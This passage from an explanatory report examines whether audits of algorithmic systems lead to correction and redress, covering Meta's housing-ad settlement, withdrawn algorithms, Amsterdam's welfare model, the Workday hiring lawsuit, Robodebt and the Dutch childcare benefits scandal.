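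On average, an advert reached 9.82% fewer people with Meta's correction system on, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advert. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because delivery became more equal without anyone gaining access. They also tested having the advertiser split the budget between groups, which reached more people from every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. *Into the Unknown* (2026) adds that Meta's system corrects adverts only on Meta's own platforms, so it doesn't help people who look for homes elsewhere.

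The settlement's targets also leave room for large disparities:

- They count views, not people. An advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a perfectly equal split.
- They count adverts, not audiences. Meta may miss the race target for 19% of adverts. In a sample of political adverts that the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views.

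The researchers do not show that Meta exploits either gap. If it did, Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, would struggle to detect it, because Guidehouse recalculates the variance from figures Meta supplies and runs no adverts of its own.

Meta says it has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts. When the researchers labelled the hair product advert as one of these, its audience was still 55–60% Black, close to the result without correction. This test involved only one advert and three audiences, so it is not conclusive. If it is typical, Meta corrected delivery where the settlement set a binding target and did much less for job adverts, where outside tests had produced some of their starkest results.

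Nobody has measured whether more people found homes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists court oversight as lasting through 27 June 2026. The outside tests took place before then, so they don't show how Meta delivers adverts without court oversight.

### How organisations come to withdraw a system

Some critics want a system withdrawn rather than improved. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 systems that people had campaigned to have abandoned, and found that organisations had abandoned 24 of them. They gathered cases from research, three incident databases, experts and web searches, and looked beyond the United States and Europe. They chose cases that covered a range of uses and had enough public documentation to reconstruct events, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new themes.

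The campaigns followed a similar course. Somebody first discovered that the system existed or that it was causing harm. Critics then investigated it, publicised their findings and drew the owner into a public argument. Finally, the owner or a government body decided what to do. Audits were usually part of the investigation. Johnson and colleagues describe large audits of specific systems as highly effective, and note that many organisations cited Gender Shades when they suspended the use or sale of face recognition. But an audit was seldom the only pressure on the owner.

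Abandoning a system took anywhere from hours to years. Oregon's human services department decided to drop a child welfare model two weeks after an Associated Press story, although the pilot had been running for four years. A US senator had contacted the department immediately after the story. Arkansas took three years to abandon an algorithm that had cut people's home care hours, and did so only after a state court ruled against it.

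Most owners abandoned their systems voluntarily, and few explained why. Every case that depended on courts or regulators to enforce existing law took much longer. The lawyers who challenged a similar system in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts.

Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that agencies use on people who may not know about them. A chatbot's users can see its mistakes and post them online, as happened with Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot. Stand-alone products are also easier to switch off. But when courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to improvise a new way to assess people.

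A system that one customer abandons may still be used by others. The study counts a product as abandoned if at least one customer stopped using it, so PredPol, which predicts where crimes will occur, is among the 24. Some cities cancelled their contracts, but dozens of others kept theirs. The company changed its name to Geolitica, and another police technology firm later acquired some of its intellectual property. Corrections may not reach every customer either. Epic replaced its sepsis model after outside researchers exposed its flaws, but many organisations kept using the original.

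### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate, then stopped it mainly because of the city's own measurements. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the case in 2025. Early tests showed the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data until the difference shrank.

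In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the pilot.

The developers' correction worked on the old data but failed with new applicants, so repeating the measurement on that data would not have revealed the problem. Amsterdam could stop more easily than most organisations because it was running a trial and had a working alternative. Its decision to stop spared applicants the model's errors, but it does not show that caseworkers treat them more fairly.

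### Which kinds of audit lead to action

*AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, by Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), compared audits by different kinds of auditor. They collected 341 academic studies of audits and auditing from 2018 to 2022. For work outside universities, they examined selected news outlets, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies. They looked for any documented consequence, from press coverage to a change in the law.

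Academic audits often had no clear effect. Of the studies that tested a product, model or algorithm, only 14% mentioned accountability in their abstracts, and few demanded a specific change. Journalists' audits had the most impact. For example, an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that had favoured rich patients in cities was dropped after an investigation by The Markup. Campaign groups often succeeded through the courts, as when the ACLU won an order that stopped Idaho's cuts to care. The effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear, partly because clients keep the work confidential.

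Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit is more likely to lead to action if it names a specific target and makes specific demands. They consider this more important than whether the auditor works for the company or whether the audit happens before or after release. Their conclusion is plausible, and Gender Shades fits it well. However, a narrow demand also makes a narrow correction more likely, a risk they acknowledge.

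The ranking of auditors is less reliable than the advice because the researchers sampled academic and journalistic audits differently. They searched for academic audits systematically, so their sample includes many that nobody noticed. For journalism, they chose two of the most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup. A fair comparison would have included the local newspapers that investigated an algorithm and got no response.

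It is also hard to credit one kind of auditor, because accounts of the Meta settlement differ. Birhane and colleagues count it among the effects of journalism. Imana and colleagues attribute the pressure for change to journalists, civil rights audits and academic research, while the Justice Department mentioned only the government's own investigation in its announcement.

### A before-and-after study of basketball referees

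Professional basketball provides better evidence that publicity alone can change behaviour. Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found that referees in the US National Basketball Association (NBA) called more fouls on a player when the crew was of a different race. The finding received wide media coverage in May 2007. Devin Pope, Price and Wolfers measured the bias again in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018).

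The researchers examined games played after the original study's data ended but before the coverage, and found that the bias had continued. It disappeared in the seasons after the coverage. The first result makes it unlikely that the bias was already fading before the coverage. Most studies of AI audits have only one measurement before publication, so they cannot rule out an earlier decline. League officials told the researchers that they had not changed referees' training or incentives, which suggests that the referees had responded to the coverage.

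The study has no comparison group of referees who had not heard about the finding. It also concerns people, who can decide to be more careful the next day, whereas a model keeps producing the same scores until somebody changes it. The person who reads about the problem may have no authority to change the model. The result is more relevant to staff who act on a model's scores, such as Allegheny's call screeners, because publicity could change their decisions even if the model stayed the same.

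### The audits that nobody writes about

Most of these cases are well known because action followed the audit, which makes audits look more effective than they are. Suppose that 10 out of 100 audits lead to a correction, and that researchers and journalists cover 9 of those 10 but only 9 of the 90 that changed nothing. Readers will find 18 accounts, half of which describe a correction, although only 10% of the audits led to one.

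*The Fall of an Algorithm* could only include cases with plenty of public documentation, so its finding that 24 of 40 systems were abandoned does not mean that campaigns succeed 60% of the time. Most auditors in the field survey had seen organisations ignore their recommendations, which suggests that inaction is common.

Some successes also go unrecorded. A company may quietly fix a fault that its own auditors found, or change a product years after an academic paper without mentioning the paper. These unrecorded cases make audits look less effective than they are. Nobody knows how many there are, but confidential audits are probably the largest source.

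Researchers could get a better estimate by listing audits when they begin and following all of them for a fixed period. Better still, they could measure 20 similar products, publish the results for 10 chosen at random and measure all 20 again a year later. The pollution experiment in Gujarat shows that random assignment is possible in auditing. For AI products, the main objection would be ethical, because the researchers would be keeping quiet about known faults in the other 10. They could reduce that problem by privately telling the companies behind those 10 about the faults at the start and publishing the results at the end. The experiment would then measure what publicity adds to a private warning.

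## Whether anyone answers for the harm

A company that corrects its software does nothing for the people it has already harmed. They get redress only if somebody has to answer for the harm, which takes four steps:

1. Someone names a responsible party.
2. That party has to explain what it did.
3. A court, regulator or other body judges the explanation.
4. The party pays, repairs the damage or accepts a penalty.

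An audit cannot make anyone take the fourth step. It can help with the first three, but each of those can fail even when the audit is sound.

### Naming the responsible party

The provider may say it only sold a tool, the deployer may say it relied on the tool, and the staff may say they followed the procedure. A federal court in California has faced this problem in a lawsuit against Workday, a business software company. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, some to manage hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected for all of them, once within an hour of applying at 12:55 a.m. Workday replied that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, not software vendors.

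Judge Rita Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor whose tool secretly rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The lawyer conceded that employers using the tool would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew what it was doing. If the vendor were exempt too, "it appears that no party would be liable", Lin wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She therefore allowed Mobley, who was suing Workday, to argue that a vendor acts as an employer's agent when the employer lets the vendor's software reject or advance applicants.

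In June 2026, Lin also rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California law depends on that of its customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the vendor answers directly for its own part in hiring. Employers may also be losing a defence, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has barred them since October from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

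These rulings make it harder for everyone involved in hiring to get claims against them dismissed early. The judge has so far decided only which claims may go ahead, not whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### What followed 1,060 incidents

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined how often anyone reaches the later steps. They used all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public, volunteer-maintained collection of AI incidents. From the summaries, they picked out 671 incidents with some response beyond words, and used a random 200 of those to list ten types of response. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to identify these responses in every incident. On a sample that people had also coded, the model was right about the response 87% of the time and about who had acted 79% of the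 time.

| Stage | Share of incidents | Responses, with number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 54% | Statement by the responsible party (541), public outcry (95) |
| Attribution | 47% | Investigation (357), legal action (176) |
| Remedy | 25% | Removal of content or recall (121), penalty (114), compensation (65) |
| Reform | 20% | Design change (112), new law or policy (79), permanent withdrawal (47) |

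Xiao and colleagues conclude that responses are mostly early, symbolic acts. AI companies made a public statement in 46.1% of incidents and paid compensation in 5.0%. The 54% figure for acknowledgement is an overstatement, since a statement counts even if the company denied everything. Tesla, for example, responded to a lawsuit over a crash by releasing vehicle logs that suggested the driver was at fault.

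Investigations often changed nothing. ProPublica exposed problems with an analytics system that the consultancy McKinsey had built for the Rikers Island jail in New York, but the jail kept using it. Regulators took part in investigations in 20.8% of incidents, the media in 7.3%, and auditors and oversight boards in 0.8%. The last figure represents about eight incidents, which is too few to trust because the model misidentified the actor a fifth of the time. Still, auditors were clearly rare.

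The totals for remedy and reform depend on how the researchers sorted the responses. In a preprint, Xiao and colleagues reported 15% for remedy and 28% for reform, apparently because they had counted removals and recalls as reform. The numbers for individual responses are more informative. Penalties count as a remedy, but the money generally goes to the state. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, while DoorDash paid $2.5 million to settle a class action over misleading tipping practices. Compensation, the only response that gives something directly to the people harmed, followed 6% of incidents.

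The true share could be higher or lower. The repository relies mainly on news reports, so it misses confidential settlements and unpublicized repairs. Many lawsuits were also unfinished when the study ended, and some will have led to payments since. But the repository also misses harms that never reached the news, and the victims of those harms probably had even less chance of compensation. Because the stages are categories rather than steps in a sequence, the figures cannot show how many investigations led to a remedy.

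### Robodebt

Two failures in public welfare show where the steps break down over several years. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services took each person's annual earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If the average exceeded what the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, they had to repay money unless they could prove that they had not under-reported.

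Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and spent the other 13 fortnights on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the department would wrongly infer that the person had failed to declare A$13,000 while on benefits.

Officials received a legal warning before the scheme started. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that ministers approved on 25 March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. By the end of 2016 the public was complaining about errors, and some critics suspected the scheme was unlawful. The department paused it in January 2017 and hired the consultancy PwC to help with operational problems.

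The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal agencies, also opened an investigation. It was the closest thing to an independent audit while the scheme was running. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, met the Ombudsman's staff that January and did not tell them about the 2014 advice. The staff later received the advice, along with a false explanation that the scheme had changed since 2014. The commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

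A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, found in 2023 that the acting Ombudsman should have had doubts despite the deception, and had neither obtained nor recommended outside legal advice. The inquiry said the Ombudsman's April 2017 report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times. The scheme resumed and ran for more than two years.

In September 2019 the government's own Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging broke the law, and later that year the Federal Court ended the scheme by ruling it unlawful. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and settled with the victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020. The successor government counts more than 500,000 victims in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into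 the Robodebt Scheme*, probably including people who received a demand but never paid. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million after lawyers reopened the case with evidence from the Royal Commission.

Few individuals faced consequences. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that 12 current and former public servants broke their code of conduct 97 times. The anti-corruption commission investigated six people and found corrupt conduct by Wilson and Mark Withnell, who had misled other officials while they prepared the 2015 proposal. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister at the time and later prime minister. It referred nobody for prosecution because courts could not admit key statements people made during its investigation.

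### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros per family. One cause was a risk model that selected applications for staff to check and could give applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. An auditor who tested only the model would have missed the other cause, a harsh reading of the law under which a parent with a small gap in the paperwork could owe a whole year's benefit.

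Officials had early warnings here too. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped and recommended compensation. The Ombudsman could not order the authority to pay, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh reading of the law until October 2019.

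Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and a few members of parliament kept asking questions. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry published on 17 December 2020, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Within a week the government promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent, and on 15 January 2021 the cabinet resigned. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but that money did not go to the parents. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the tax authority.

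The two ombudsmen failed in different ways. The Australian one reached a reassuring conclusion on incomplete evidence, while the Dutch one was right but lacked the power to enforce its conclusion. In Australia, a court forced repayment. In the Netherlands, the courts had made things worse, and the press and parliament forced repayment instead. In both countries, a government lawyer had identified the central problem years before anyone agreed to repay all the victims. An outsider who could see that legal advice and act on it would probably have helped more than further measurement of the harm.

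### An audit as evidence

Audit results can help either side in a lawsuit. A claimant can cite a disparity to support the first part of a discrimination claim, or use an internal report to show that the company knew about a problem. A company can present good results as evidence that it took care. Regulators can use audits in the same ways and often have the power to demand them.

Mobley and the other applicants who joined the lawsuit have struggled to get such evidence. In January 2026 they were still waiting for Workday's bias audit documents. *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) puts some of the blame on their own lawyers, who had received a list of Workday's customers three months earlier but had not yet demanded records from any of those customers.

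In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests secret. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the reasoning in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests, used the results to give advice and sent nothing to a regulator. The applicants objected that Workday had advertised its testing in a public fact sheet. The judge replied that Workday had not given up the privilege by mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit.

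Workday can therefore use its tests to reassure the public without showing the results to people who say its software harmed them. In June it said that it tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups" (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). It would probably lose the protection if it made the same argument in court, as the law firm Houston Harbaugh warns its clients in *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*.

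The applicants would need hiring records to run their own tests. The judge would not order Workday to produce the applicant data because its customers own that data under their contracts, as CDF Labor Law (2026) explains. The applicants had already asked outside parties for data, and some had told them to get it from Workday, so it was as unclear who had to provide the evidence as who was responsible for the decisions. Workday did have to hand over its federal reports on its own workforce, which it hires using the same tools.

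Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group, and to break up an age discrimination claim that more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday says there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them. It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the available data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

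Workday also points out that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak because people who join a lawsuit about rejections have already been rejected, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the software made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would cover everyone who applied, including those who got the job.

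The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Lin splits up the group, each person would have to prove a separate case against a large company, and few could afford to.

### How fear of liability discourages honest audits

A company's lawyers have good reason to prefer that nobody looks for discrimination, as auditors said in the field survey. Suppose that a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its hiring software discriminates. If it does, the company has a 5% chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit without an audit and a 40% chance once an audit has documented the problem:

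expected cost of the audit = 0.30 × (0.40 − 0.05) × $10 million = $1.05 million

That is almost twice the roughly $547,000 that New York City could fine a company for using an unaudited tool for a year, so the company would save money by breaking the city's law. The calculation leaves out the benefit of correcting the software before it harms more people and leads to more claims. A company that expects to be caught anyway would give that benefit more weight.

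Privilege may encourage companies to test by removing most of this deterrent, but the people harmed may never see the results. Houston Harbaugh advises companies to have lawyers design such tests from the start and to keep them separate from legally required audits, since material prepared for a regulator is unlikely to be privileged. A company that follows this advice could keep its most thorough tests secret and publish only a narrow audit. The weaker protection for material prepared for regulators also strengthens the case for compulsory audits, because claimants are more likely to obtain them.

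### Protection, duties to respond and deadlines

A full shield from liability for published audits would weaken the position of the people harmed. A narrower rule could protect the auditor's analysis but require companies to keep the underlying records and give them to claimants, who could then test the system themselves. The Workday ruling drew on an older case that similarly treated the lawyers' choices about how to analyse the data as privileged, but not the raw data. The requirement to keep records matters because they may otherwise be lost, and the applicants complained that Workday had not kept its audit data from 2023 and 2024. Privacy is the main objection to such a rule, since companies would have to store sensitive information about millions of people for years.

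Staff also need protection. In both welfare scandals, the most important document was legal advice that officials kept to themselves. If staff had had a protected way to send such advice straight to an ombudsman, the Australian scheme might have ended two years earlier. This would have helped less in the Netherlands, where the Ombudsman reached the right conclusion without the memo but could not enforce it.

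A duty to respond would address that weakness. Large online platforms in the EU already have a month to act on an unfavourable audit or justify doing nothing. Australia has adopted the Royal Commission's recommendations on how agencies deal with the Ombudsman, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission expects these recommendations to prevent a repeat. Companies already respond to about half of publicised incidents, usually with a statement, so a useful duty would have to specify what the response contains, such as the number of people harmed, the compensation offered and the results of a repeat test.

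Deadlines would matter most to people who cannot wait. Mobley sued in 2023 and will not know until 2027 whether thousands of others can stay in the case. But a rushed organisation may correct the problem badly, and working out whether a system caused a harm can take longer than any reasonable deadline allows. An agency could be required to stop collecting disputed debts within days but given months to find out who is owed money.

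### Whether audits displace stronger measures

Supporters of audits argue that every stronger measure depends on evidence. A court cannot award damages until someone shows that a person was harmed and that the defendant was responsible. A claim can falter without records, as the missing age data in the Workday case shows. Regulators also need findings before they can punish a particular company. Before the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, it had to establish what the company had done.

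Critics reply that audits help keep harmful systems in use by turning a debate about whether a system should exist into one about its error rates. Xiao and colleagues note the related criticism that audits often reduce a company's future risk without repairing past harm. Critics would prefer legislators to ban the most dangerous uses, or to make companies pay for harm whether or not they were careless.

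Robodebt strongly supports the critics. A review that should have stopped the scheme helped restart it, and because the method was unlawful, better accuracy would not have justified it. Legislators can also ban a use they consider wrong in principle without first counting its victims. Stricter liability would do less to remove the need for audits, because claimants would still have to link their injury to the system. It would also give companies a reason to look for harm early, as long as they expected to pay for it.

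Nobody has measured whether audit laws make bans or stricter liability less likely. The danger that they do is greatest where a good audit result protects a company from claims by the people it has harmed, as the provision that legislators dropped from California's SB 813 would have done.
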